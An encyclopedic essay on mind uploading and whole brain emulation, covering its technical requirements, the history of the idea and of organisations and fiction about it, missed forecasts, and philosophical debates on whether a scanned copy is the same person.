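# Mind Uploading and Whole Brain Emulation as a Future for Humans

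## What mind uploading means and what it would require

Mind uploading is the proposal that a living or recently dead person could continue as software, by copying the structure and workings of their brain into a computer. Nobody has done this to a person or any other mammal, but some people already have to decide what they think of it. A dying woman in the United States, for instance, can arrange for technicians to treat her brain after death with chemicals that hold the tissue in place. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page gives the price as $45,000 and offers "a potential chance at revival". One route to revival would be to scan the brain and run it on a computer, and the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth hopes to preserve brains at death well enough for someone to do this later, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*. *Physician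 estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) surveyed 334 US physicians, whose median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information for revival. Even if it does, she still has to ask whether the resulting software would be her.

Specialists often prefer the term whole brain emulation, which means a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail, as well as its outputs. The neuroscientist Randal Koene dislikes the phrase "mind uploading" because it suggests a self that travels from one place to another. He plans to upload his own brain, according to Popular Science's *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer*. He wants to build a complete working duplicate, according to How We Get To Next's *would you like to be uploaded to a computer when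 you die*. Uploading always concerns a particular person, whereas an emulation could be of a human brain in general. From here on, "upload" means a running emulation of a particular person.

### What there is to copy

A neuron is a cell that collects signals on branching fibres and sends its own along another fibre, the axon. When incoming signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon. The spike then reaches synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, it releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. These changes, along with the growth and loss of connections, are called plasticity, and they are how a brain learns and remembers. An upload without plasticity might have a person's old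 memories but would form no lasting new ones.

The connectome is the complete map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. It resembles a circuit diagram with many of the component values missing. The map shows which neurons share a synapse, but how strongly one neuron drives another depends on receptors, ion channels and other molecules that ordinary electron microscope images barely reveal. Hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons respond) also affect the circuit.

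The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is based on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later count of five older women's brains points to between 61 and 73 billion. This uncertainty changes the size of the uploading job by less than a factor of two. The number of synapses is far less certain, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. They also put typical baseline firing rates in human cortex and hippocampus at 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, based mostly on recordings in patients, with some cortical neurons averaging 10 to 20 or more during a task.

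Zanichelli and colleagues name three capabilities that emulation needs. Researchers must record the activity of neurons in a living brain. They must map the brain's structure down to the synapse, and current methods require slicing and imaging a dead brain to do this. They must also use these data to build and run a model, and connect it to a real or simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements. Recordings provide many of the values that are missing from the wiring diagram, and researchers later use them to test the model. They are also the hardest data to get in humans, because only implanted electrodes can record single neurons, and these electrodes cover very small regions. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons expects researchers to fill such gaps by pooling data from many individuals, and expects the first emulations to be generic as a result. Such an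 emulation of a human brain would fall short of an upload, which must reproduce a particular person's mind.

### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical roadmap that gave the field most of its vocabulary, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them, whereas an emulation reproduces those processes too. Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by imitating its processor and memory. The imitation extends only to a certain level of detail, copying the stored bits and what happens to them but ignoring the currents in the original chips.

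They also gave a mathematical version. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, and let I be its inputs. A rule f determines the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g turns states into behaviour, giving the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has states X(t) and its own rule F. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and a closely matching starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if each of its states can also be paired with exactly one brain state so that F is the same rule as f.

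Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding, because two copies of a chaotic system diverge after even the smallest initial difference, and as few as three neurons can form a chaotic system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard would act as the person might have acted, though its behavior would not match the person's exactly.

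Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, however, it will most likely invent an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A language model made to imitate a person from writings, recordings or interviews is a digital replica, and by these definitions it is a simulation, however convincing it becomes.

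Zanichelli and colleagues measure how faithful an emulation is separately from whether it counts as one, and they call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Schons would require a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, plasticity, and at least some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

Sandberg and Bostrom hope to limit how much detail an emulation must copy by relying on what they call scale separation. In a system with this property, fine detail affects the larger pattern only through a few summary quantities. Engineers can predict a laser's behaviour without following each atom, for example, but turbulence in a fluid allows no such shortcut. If the brain has a cut-off of this kind, perhaps at the level of synapses or chemical concentrations, a model can leave out everything below it; otherwise, whole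 brain emulation is infeasible. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* reports that the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung worried that an upload might have to include every atom, which would take computing power he considered out of reach.

In an informal poll at a 2007 Oxford workshop on brain emulation, most of the experts thought the necessary level of detail lay between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside cells. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved. If some such level of detail is enough, people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need to know its parts, their arrangement, and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours.

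### Ways of uploading

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sorts the possible procedures mainly by what happens to the original brain.

- **Destructive uploading.** Technicians freeze the brain, section it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the result into a computer model. Many people expect this to be the first form to become feasible.
- **Gradual uploading.** A tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to imitate its behaviour, and takes its place. Devices repeat this across the brain until no biological neurons remain. The person could be awake throughout, and the process might take hours or years.
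- **Nondestructive uploading.** A scanner records the brain in enough detail without harming it. Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. If it did exist, the original person would get up and walk away, and there would be two claimants to one life.
- **Reconstructive uploading.** There is no complete scan. The builder works back from whatever records survive, such as partial brain images, genetic material, video, letters and the testimony of friends.

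Destructive and nondestructive uploading are both forms of scan-and-copy, which means recording the whole brain and then building an emulation from the record. Gradual uploading, or gradual replacement, has no separate moment of copying. Reconstruction from letters and video has a different aim from a digital replica. Chalmers imagines a superintelligent AI using these records to infer something close to a functional isomorph, a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of the original brain. Ordinary records probably could not hold enough information for that, for the reason given in the diary example.

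The copy can also start running immediately or after a delay. The woman facing the $45,000 decision would rely on a delayed upload, probably a destructive one. Until then, she would be legally dead and her brain would be in storage for an unknown length of time.

### Behaviour, consciousness and identity

"Would uploading work?" can mean three things. Would the upload behave like the person? Would it be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experiences? And would it be the same person, so that someone who is going to be uploaded can expect to have its experiences?

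Sandberg and Bostrom set separate criteria of success for behaviour, consciousness and identity. For behaviour, they imagined a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if people who know the original person cannot tell its answers from that person's. For consciousness, the emulation must have the kind of subjective states the original brain would have had. For identity, the original person must have reason to care about the emulation as their own future self. They then set consciousness and identity aside and wrote about the engineering, as did Zanichelli and colleagues in 2025. Technical progress reports therefore bear mostly on behaviour and are not evidence about whether a person would survive uploading.

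A system's behaviour does not establish whether it is conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so silicon could support it as well as cells do. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, and on their view a perfect imitation could have no inner life. Even under the functionalist theory in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), two systems with the same behaviour and the same reports about themselves may differ in experience if their relevant internal structure differs. This is one reason the line between simulation and emulation matters outside engineering. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert forecaster put the probability that conscious computers are possible in principle at 90%. That estimate covers every conceivable computer system, so one can accept it and still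 doubt that a particular upload would be conscious.

A conscious upload is not necessarily the same person as the original. Chalmers illustrates this with a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. Survival does depend partly on consciousness, though, since an upload with no experience at all could hardly count as survival in the sense people care about.

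Asking an upload whether it has survived would not settle the question. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying, one respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would express enthusiasm by definition, so it would say that it had survived whether or not it had.

### Where people stand

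People who think a person can survive scan-and-copy usually start from psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, character and intention that link a person at one time to a person at a later time. If the process preserves those chains, they think the person has survived. Proponents disagree about branching, where one person has two or more simultaneous successors. Some say the person continues along every branch. Others think identity lies mainly in memories, and *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes that on this view deleting a branch might sometimes be permissible, as long as the memories persist.

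A more cautious position is that only gradual replacement preserves the person, because the intermediate stages carry identity from the old brain to the new one and a scan skips them. Chalmers does not go that far. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading and leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. He cites a 2009 survey of professional philosophers that asked about teletransportation, a closely related case, rather than uploading. In teletransportation, a machine destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

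Others hold that a person would survive neither procedure. Some of them deny that an upload would be conscious. Others accept that it would have a mind but say that a person lasts only as long as a particular living brain or organism. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the argument from neuron-by-neuron replacement on the grounds that consciousness is not physical.

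Schons guesses that a first human emulation might come by the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years, and even that would be a generic one. Superintelligent AI may well arrive sooner. It could then develop uploading quickly or, as *planning for preservation in the age of ai* warns, leave no humans alive to upload.

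## The history of the idea: thinkers, organisations and fiction

The idea of replacing a brain with artificial parts is older than the electronic computer. J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and Marxist, published it in 1929 in a short book about how humanity might escape its limits. He thought people should leave the planet, as McCray explains in *Worldly Devils* (2015), and leave their bodies too.

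### From Bernal to the 2008 roadmap

Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* imagines an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must choose between giving up his body and dying. Surgeons keep his brain alive on circulating blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog, and connect its nerves to instruments and machinery. Bernal expected this to become the normal second stage of life, after 60 to 120 years in the flesh. The brain would sit in a short, rigid cylinder and might last for 300 to 1,000 years. He also wrote that replacing a brain cell with "a synthetic apparatus" would not break the continuity of consciousness, so a brain with replaceable parts could last practically for ever. This is gradual replacement, though Bernal gave no argument for it. His scheme did not involve computers or copying people.

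Early science fiction also kept the organic brain. In Neil R. Jones's "The Jameson Satellite" (1931), aliens find a professor's frozen corpse in orbit after 40 million years and move the brain into a robot. *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993) counts it among the first stories of its kind. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), minds are kept without their original brains. The central computer of a far-future city stores the citizens' minds, makes bodies for them, and stores the minds again when the bodies die. The novelist Damien Broderick denied that this was uploading, since the city is "just storing frozen patterns" (*the upload meme in sf*, Broderick, 2002). He is right if an upload has to be running, but Clarke contributed the idea that a person is information, which a machine can keep and restore. By 1969 Frederik Pohl had published "The Schematic Man",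 whose protagonist turns himself into a computer program, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload*.

Scientists were making similar proposals by then. Prisco (2010) quotes a 1971 journal article by George M. Martin, a researcher on ageing, called "Brief proposal on immortality: an interim solution". Martin assumed that science would keep growing exponentially and eventually find ways to read the information in "cryobiologically preserved brains" into computers much faster than neurons. People who pay for brain preservation today are relying on much the same plan. *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, describes a slow transfer that the physicist Jonathan Boswell preferred. Doctors would implant electrodes in an ageing patient's brain years before death to link it to a machine. The machine's cameras would take over as the patient's eyes failed, and the brain and the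 machine would come to share the work of thinking until the body died.

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the best-known procedure for uploading. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes a robot surgeon that scans a clump of about 100 neurons in a conscious patient and writes a program that models it. The patient holds a button that switches between the clump and the program. Once the patient is satisfied that pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next. Moravec also described most of the consequences that people still discuss, including control over the speed of thought, backup copies, travel by laser beam and the merging of memories. In his view of survival, which he called "pattern identity", a person is the pattern and process in their head and body, whatever machinery supports it.

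Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) brought these ideas to general readers. Leithauser (1989) reviewed it for The New Yorker in *No Loyalty to DNA*, and The New York Review of Books also reviewed it. Fear of death was only part of Moravec's motive. He expected machines to overtake people, and in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) saw little point in a long life spent "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines".

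A year after *Mind Children*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote a technical report that Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis of brain emulation. He replaced the robot surgeon with electron microscopes that would image slices of brain in parallel and software that would trace the cells. He predicted that a complete analysis of the human brain's connections was "only a few decades away". In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson made the first study of how copyable minds would affect an economy.

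The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought uploading to a much larger readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued from the exponential growth of computing that uploading would succeed by the end of the 2030s, and he proposed scanning the brain from inside with tiny machines in its blood vessels. Sandberg and Bostrom examined a related design by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, in which a network of fibres carries data out of the living brain. They calculated that the fibres would have 41% of the volume of the brain's blood and might impede its flow.

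The 2008 roadmap grew out of the Oxford workshop of May 2007. By then enthusiasts had a more technical name for the goal, "whole brain emulation", which Singularity Weblog credits to Randal Koene. Sandberg and Bostrom added a discipline they took from the computer scientist Nick Szabo and called "falsifiable design", under which anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its unchecked assumptions and experiments that could prove them wrong. AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation, although they thought emulation had the advantage of a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of how far off success was.

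### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. Its early model had 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and about 100 million synapses, and ran on 8,192 processors. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade, according to Schons (2025) in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The public knew it as an attempt to simulate a human brain. Its stated purposes were scientific and medical, and did not include uploading people.

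In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management. The project's leaders then moved it towards shared software, brain atlases and computing services, and it ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. Schons credits the effort with useful tools and data, and reports that Blue Brain published partial rat models of up to 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of the brain. These models had to assume which neurons connect to which, because nobody had imaged more than about a cubic millimetre of rodent brain in enough detail, and more money and faster computers could not make up for the missing data.

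### Advocates and companies

The organisations that do want uploading are far smaller. Kenneth Hayworth founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which uses prizes to encourage better methods of preservation. He told Air & Space Magazine that the ability to revive a frozen body "isn't really on the horizon". An essay on the foundation's site, *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, imagines the grandchildren of people now alive looking back from 2110, when uploading is commonplace, and concluding that their grandparents died because they could not accept that they were physical machines. But someone can accept that they are a physical machine and still think that a copy of it would be somebody else.

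Koene's Carboncopies Foundation has nearly 100 team members and works on every stage of emulation, from collecting data to ethics. Its main project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, addresses the problem of checking a reconstruction when nobody knows the right answer. Software grows an artificial brain with a known function hidden in it, then produces the images and recordings that a laboratory would get from real tissue. Contestants try to rebuild the brain from these data, and the organisers compare the result with the original. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation also offer $100,000 to the first team that reads a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. In November 2025 they awarded $25,000 to each of four papers that made progress towards this goal.

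Carboncopies (2025) wrote in its newsletter that "the question is no longer whether brain emulation is becoming feasible", only how quickly. It gives a better guide to the state of the field in the same newsletter when it concedes that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

The Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to give people artificial bodies in four stages: a robot controlled by thought, a robot that houses a living human brain, an artificial brain that receives a person's mind, and a body made of light. Terasem, founded by the entrepreneurs Martine and Bina Rothblatt, uses personal records instead of the brain. Its members store "mindfiles" of photographs, writings and answers to questions, in the hope that future software can turn them into a conscious version of the person. These files hold far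 too little information to reproduce a brain, so Terasem can build only a digital replica today.

By 2023 the case for developing emulation quickly had more to do with AI. Thirty researchers met near Oxford for Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), partly because many of them now expected human-level AI sooner than they once had. They asked whether a faster route to emulation could produce software minds with human values in time to make AI less dangerous. They also voted on which projects to fund, awarding $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. First prize went towards a survey of ways to image neurons, synapses and the proteins in their membranes. Many of the people doing the planning were the same as sixteen years earlier. Hanson, Hayworth, Koene and the entrepreneur Todd Huffman had all attended the 2007 workshop, and Sandberg co-chaired this one.

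Private companies have since joined them. Nectome and Sparks work on preserving brains. Carboncopies lists three ventures that hope to turn wiring diagrams into working models: Memazing, ConnectomicAGI, and Eon Systems, which has built a simulated fruit fly. Sebastian Seung, who once worried that an upload might have to include every atom, is behind Memazing. None of these companies offers to upload a person.

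### Missed deadlines

People have been predicting when this technology, or the computers it needs, will arrive for almost fifty years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) expected that a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain within ten years. The table lists this forecast with some later ones.

| Forecaster | What was due | Date | Position in December 2026 |
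|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Brain-equivalent computing for $1 million | 1988 | Missed |
| Markram, 2009 | A detailed model of a human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| 2045 Initiative, 2011 | A living human brain in a robot body | 2025 | Missed |
| Robert McIntyre of Nectome, 2023 | A possible human upload | 2028 | Open |
| 2045 Initiative, 2011 | A mind moved to an artificial brain | 2035 | Open |
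| Kurzweil, 2005 | Successful uploading | Late 2030s | Open |
| Pohl and Moravec, 1993 | A "mind transplant" for a dying patient | 2013 to 2043 | Open |

McIntyre's date is the closest. He told the Foresight Institute workshop that a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for under $100 million. Merkle's "few decades" has no exact end, but 37 years have passed since his prediction. When Schons wrote in October 2025, researchers had complete maps for nine worms and two fruit flies.

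Moravec's second hardware forecast was better than his first. In *After Life* he based it on the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying some ten results a second, and a computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce each result. That makes a billion instructions a second for the retina. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons but 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 and got 10 trillion instructions a second. He expected supercomputers to reach this in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he still expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

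Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, ahead of schedule, and a good graphics card can now do the same, but uploading did not follow. One reason is that a fast computer is no use without the data to run on it. Moravec's figure may also have been far too low. Schons estimates that modelling one neuron and its synapses takes 1 to 10 million operations a second, which for 86 billion neurons comes to roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's total.

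Enthusiasts have sometimes announced success too early. Koene told Vice that someone had already uploaded a worm's mind and that a fruit fly's might follow in ten years. Nobody had uploaded the worm according to the standard his own foundation used in 2025.

### What fiction added

Uploading became almost a cliché in the years after Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Later writers could take the technology for granted and explore what living with it would be like.

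In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), wealth determines how much computing power an upload gets. The uploads, called Copies, run much slower than the people outside, and the poorest run slowest. Their virtual worlds lack detail because simulating it would take too much computing power. Early in the book, a man wakes as a Copy and finds that he cannot shut himself down because his original has removed the option. The two share nearly every memory but already want different things. Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) opens with software creating a new mind that has no human original. In the novel's future, most people live as software, and only some of them once had bodies.

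Moving a personality from body to body is an older theme. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Identity Transfer* describes a 1945 novel by A. E. van Vogt whose hero wakes in a new body each time someone kills him. In Richard Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2002), everyone has a recording device in the spine, but only the very rich can pay for remote backups and a supply of fresh bodies, so they live for centuries. One of them hires a detective to investigate his own death, which he cannot remember because it happened after his last backup. The television comedy *Upload* (2020–2025) shows a similar inequality among the dead, who live in a corporate resort at their relatives' expense. Residents on the cheapest plan freeze when they run out of data.

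In other works the uploads are captives. Some of the civilisations in Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010) run virtual hells, where they torture the dead to keep the living obedient, and other societies go to war to close them. The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, takes the form of an encyclopaedia article about the first usable scan of a human brain. The scan has become a standard research file, and the article calmly explains how to get the most work out of it before it becomes confused. The man who was scanned lost control of it long ago. In the animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023), a technology company tells an engineer's wife and daughter that his scan failed, then secretly keeps him working.

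In "San Junipero", a 2016 episode of *Black Mirror*, elderly people visit a simulated seaside town for a few hours a week before choosing whether to be uploaded there permanently when they die. One of the two main characters intends to refuse. Her daughter died before the technology existed, and her husband turned it down for that reason.

### Whether fiction influenced researchers and the public

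Koene is the clearest case of a scientist influenced by fiction. He told Vice that he read *The City and the Stars* at 13, and East Bay Express quotes the idea he took from it, that "everything is information". He told the story again in Carboncopies' *Mind Uploading in Popular Culture Part I* (2019). All three accounts come from Koene himself, decades after the event, and they suggest that the novel gave shape to wishes he already had. He was frustrated by how little anyone can do in a lifetime, and as the son of a particle physicist he had grown up believing that people could build anything from its atoms.

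Moravec's debt to fiction is easier to check because he acknowledged it in print. *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes a transfer method from *True Names*, in which an old woman with dementia keeps writing programs to replace her failing abilities and hopes to finish before she dies. He presented it as one option alongside several surgical ones. Moravec, a roboticist, also wrote an article with the novelist Pohl that mixes a short story with an explanation of the engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom singled out Egan's fiction for its technical and philosophical detail, but their engineering does not rely on it.

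Scientists have influenced fiction too. Two Berkeley researchers on brain-computer interfaces, Michel Maharbiz and Jose Carmena, advised the makers of the film *Transcendence* (2014). Koene liked the early scenes but could not see how the characters transferred a whole brain's data through what looked like an ethernet cable.

Much less evidence supports claims about the wider public. The magazine reviews of *Mind Children* show that the idea reached educated readers, but not that it changed their minds. In surveys, the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who know more science fiction tend to approve more of uploading. Reading it may have made them more favourable, or they may have chosen such stories because they already liked the idea.

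## The case that a scanned and rebuilt person survives

Suppose technicians scan a terminally ill woman called Ruth on Monday without harming her, and she dies on Friday. On Saturday they start two identical uploads from the scan, and each wakes up believing that she is Ruth and that it is still Monday. Suppose also that both uploads are conscious and that the scan captured everything relevant to Ruth's mind. Optimists about uploading think that Ruth has survived, or at least has something about as good as survival. They disagree about which of these is true, and about what Ruth should have feared during the week.

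### Persons as patterns of memory and character

The optimists' view goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. He defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places" (quoted in Walker, 2011, *Personal Identity and Uploading*). Locke thought that memory is what makes someone the same person across those times and places. According to Parfit (1984) in *Reasons and Persons*, he even claimed that someone cannot have committed a crime unless they now remember it.

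Requiring a person to remember their past directly is too strict, since people forget most of what they do. Psychological continuity requires only overlapping chains of connections, such as memories. A woman of eighty may have forgotten being ten, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten. The philosopher Eric Olson, a critic of uploading, explains that an upload would seem to have this continuity because its mental properties would resemble yours and result from them, much as yours today resemble and result from yesterday's.

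Optimists also need Moravec's idea that a person is a pattern, which can survive a change of medium. "Roses are red" is the same sentence in ink, in speech or in Morse code, as Gäb (2023) points out in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*.

Parfit tested people's beliefs about survival with a story about a teletransporter. A traveller on Earth presses a button, and a scanner destroys his body as it records every cell. The scanner sends the record by radio to a machine on Mars, which uses it to build a new body. The man on Mars remembers pressing the button, and he has the cut the traveller got shaving that morning.

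Anyone who thinks the traveller is dead has to explain the cases between ordinary life and complete replacement. Parfit imagines a range of separate operations in which surgeons replace 1%, 30%, 90% or, as the teletransporter does, all of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. Every patient wakes up with the right memories and claims to have survived. If replacing 1% is harmless and replacing 100% is fatal, then either some exact percentage separates life from death, though no experiment could find it, or there is no answer to whether some patients survived. Parfit thinks most people would find it easier to accept that every patient survives.

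Parfit himself draws a different conclusion, because he also considers a second range of operations, in which the new cells match Greta Garbo's. Patients further along this range have more of her memories and features and fewer of their own. The last patient is simply a copy of Garbo, so nobody can say that every patient in this range survives. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases "Will it be me?" is an empty question, because someone who knows which cells and memories remain already knows everything there is to know. He compares it to asking whether a club that people restart years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club.

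Walker's examples give people better reasons to accept a copy. In one, you will have a stroke within twelve hours that destroys many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens cannot prevent it, but they can build a replica of you with healthy arteries if only one of you lives. Most people Walker asked preferred that the replica live, although most of the students and friends he asked about the teletransporter would not step into it. In another example, scientists discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body each night to protect them from radiation. Walker thinks hardly anyone would conclude that they were born last night and that their children belong to somebody else.

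The second example is less decisive than it looks. People would probably keep their names, jobs and children whatever they believed had happened last night, because nobody else could take up those lives. The example shows only that a copy can inherit a life, which even a pessimist about survival can accept.

Whether people regard teletransportation as survival or death depends heavily on their theory of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey of philosophers, 67% of those who favoured a psychological theory called it survival and 22% called it death. Among those who favoured a biological theory, 12% called it survival and 70% called it death.

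### Chalmers's argument from nondestructive uploading

Parfit calls the second half of his story the Branch-Line Case. After years of safe trips, the traveller presses the button and nothing seems to happen. A new scanner has recorded his body without destroying it, but it has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. He talks by video to his replica on Mars, who promises to love his wife, bring up his children and finish his book. If the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing, so they seem to be two people.

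Chalmers uses the same idea in an argument about uploading. In his example, a scanner copies Dave's brain without damaging it, which results in two conscious beings, BioDave in the original body and DigiDave in a computer.

1. If the original survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives the scan, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
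3. So after a destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.

"Is" here means being one and the same person, which philosophers call numerical identity. Chalmers and his imagined twin are exactly alike, but they are two people. The first premise seems right because BioDave has the obvious claim to be Dave, and to keep his friends and belongings. The second seems right because the scan and the software could be the same in both cases. The only difference would then be whether another man is still alive, and it is hard to see how that could affect who DigiDave is.

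The conclusion follows from the premises, so an optimist must reject one of them or deny that survival requires identity.

### Closest-continuer theories

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person continues as their "closest continuer", the later being most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. BioDave is Dave's closest continuer while BioDave lives. If the scan destroys BioDave, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer, so the second premise is false. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, defends a version in which closeness depends on psychological, biological, spatial and temporal connections.

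Ruth is still Ruth until Friday. If the technicians start one upload on Saturday, it may be Ruth again after a day's absence. If they start two, both are equally close to her, and Walker notes that Nozick's theory cannot choose between equal copies, so Ruth does not survive. On this theory, Ruth should fear a technician starting a second copy, because she would then not survive, even though the first upload would notice nothing and would have exactly the same memories and character.

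Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a chapter of the same book, shows how strange this becomes when the copies are made at different times. A traveller wakes up on Mars, and then scientists near Jupiter use the same record to make another replica. If survival requires having no rival, the man on Mars stops existing at that moment and a new person begins in his body, though nobody around him sees any change. The philosopher Bernard Williams had argued that whether a future person is me should depend only on the relation between us, and that something so important should not depend on a trivial fact. Closest-continuer theories fail the first requirement, and arguably the second.

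Their defenders accept that outside facts matter. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, argues that Nozick adopted an externalist theory because the problem cannot be solved by considering only the person and the successor. Brown admits that the ban on branching is arbitrary, but thinks the theory gives the right answers about amnesia, brain transplants and teletransportation. When a surgeon divides a brain, Brown would break the tie by asking which half preserves more of what the person valued. That test cannot help Ruth, whose uploads are identical. Starting one an hour earlier might break the tie, since closeness in time is one of the factors Brown counts, but then who Ruth is would depend on when the technicians started each upload.

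### Branching and type/token theories

Other optimists reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But if DigiDave and BioDave are both Dave, then logically DigiDave is BioDave, even though one may have a headache while the other feels fine. Thomas Reid raised the same difficulty for Locke in 1785, arguing that if one being's consciousness could pass to others, twenty beings might be a single person.

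Michael Cerullo accepts branching. According to Brown, he drops the requirement of numerical identity, so one person can continue in several streams of consciousness. On this view, Ruth survives as both uploads, and the extra copy does her no harm. Brown objects that if anything is fundamental to our idea of identity, it is that there is only one of me. Cerullo can reply that people formed this idea in a world without copying machines. Even if Cerullo is right that Ruth will continue, the branch she is living on when Friday comes is about to end, and neither upload will remember anything that has happened on it since Monday.

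The philosopher David Lewis tried to keep the ordinary logic of identity by counting more people than we normally would. On his view, when a person divides in two, two people shared the body all along. By the same reasoning, three people would have been sitting in Ruth's chair on Sunday: one who dies on Friday and two who wake up on Saturday. The number of people in the chair would then depend on how many uploads somebody started six days later. Parfit admires Lewis's ingenuity but thinks all such proposals distort the concept of a person too much.

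Walker's solution uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, the page has twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in millions of copies. Walker thinks "same person" is ambiguous in the same way. Ruth's body is a token, which dies on Friday, and the uploads are two new tokens of the Ruth type. The type survives, but losing the original token is still a real loss, which explains why people hesitate to use a teletransporter just to avoid three weeks of space travel. A large enough benefit can make the loss worth accepting, as in the stroke example. Ruth's body is dying anyway, so on this theory she has every reason to agree to the scan, though it still makes sense for her to be somewhat sad on Friday.

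Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading can preserve a person only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have as many instances as a book has copies. Most theories of identity treat a mind as a particular concrete thing, and Goldwater concludes that Chalmers's defence of uploading fails because it does so too. One difficulty with treating persons as abstract is that an abstract object such as *Hamlet* has no experiences. Printed copies of the play also have no stake in their own survival, but Ruth is a token, a particular instance of her type, and she does not want to die. Telling her that her type will continue helps only if the type is what she wants to preserve.

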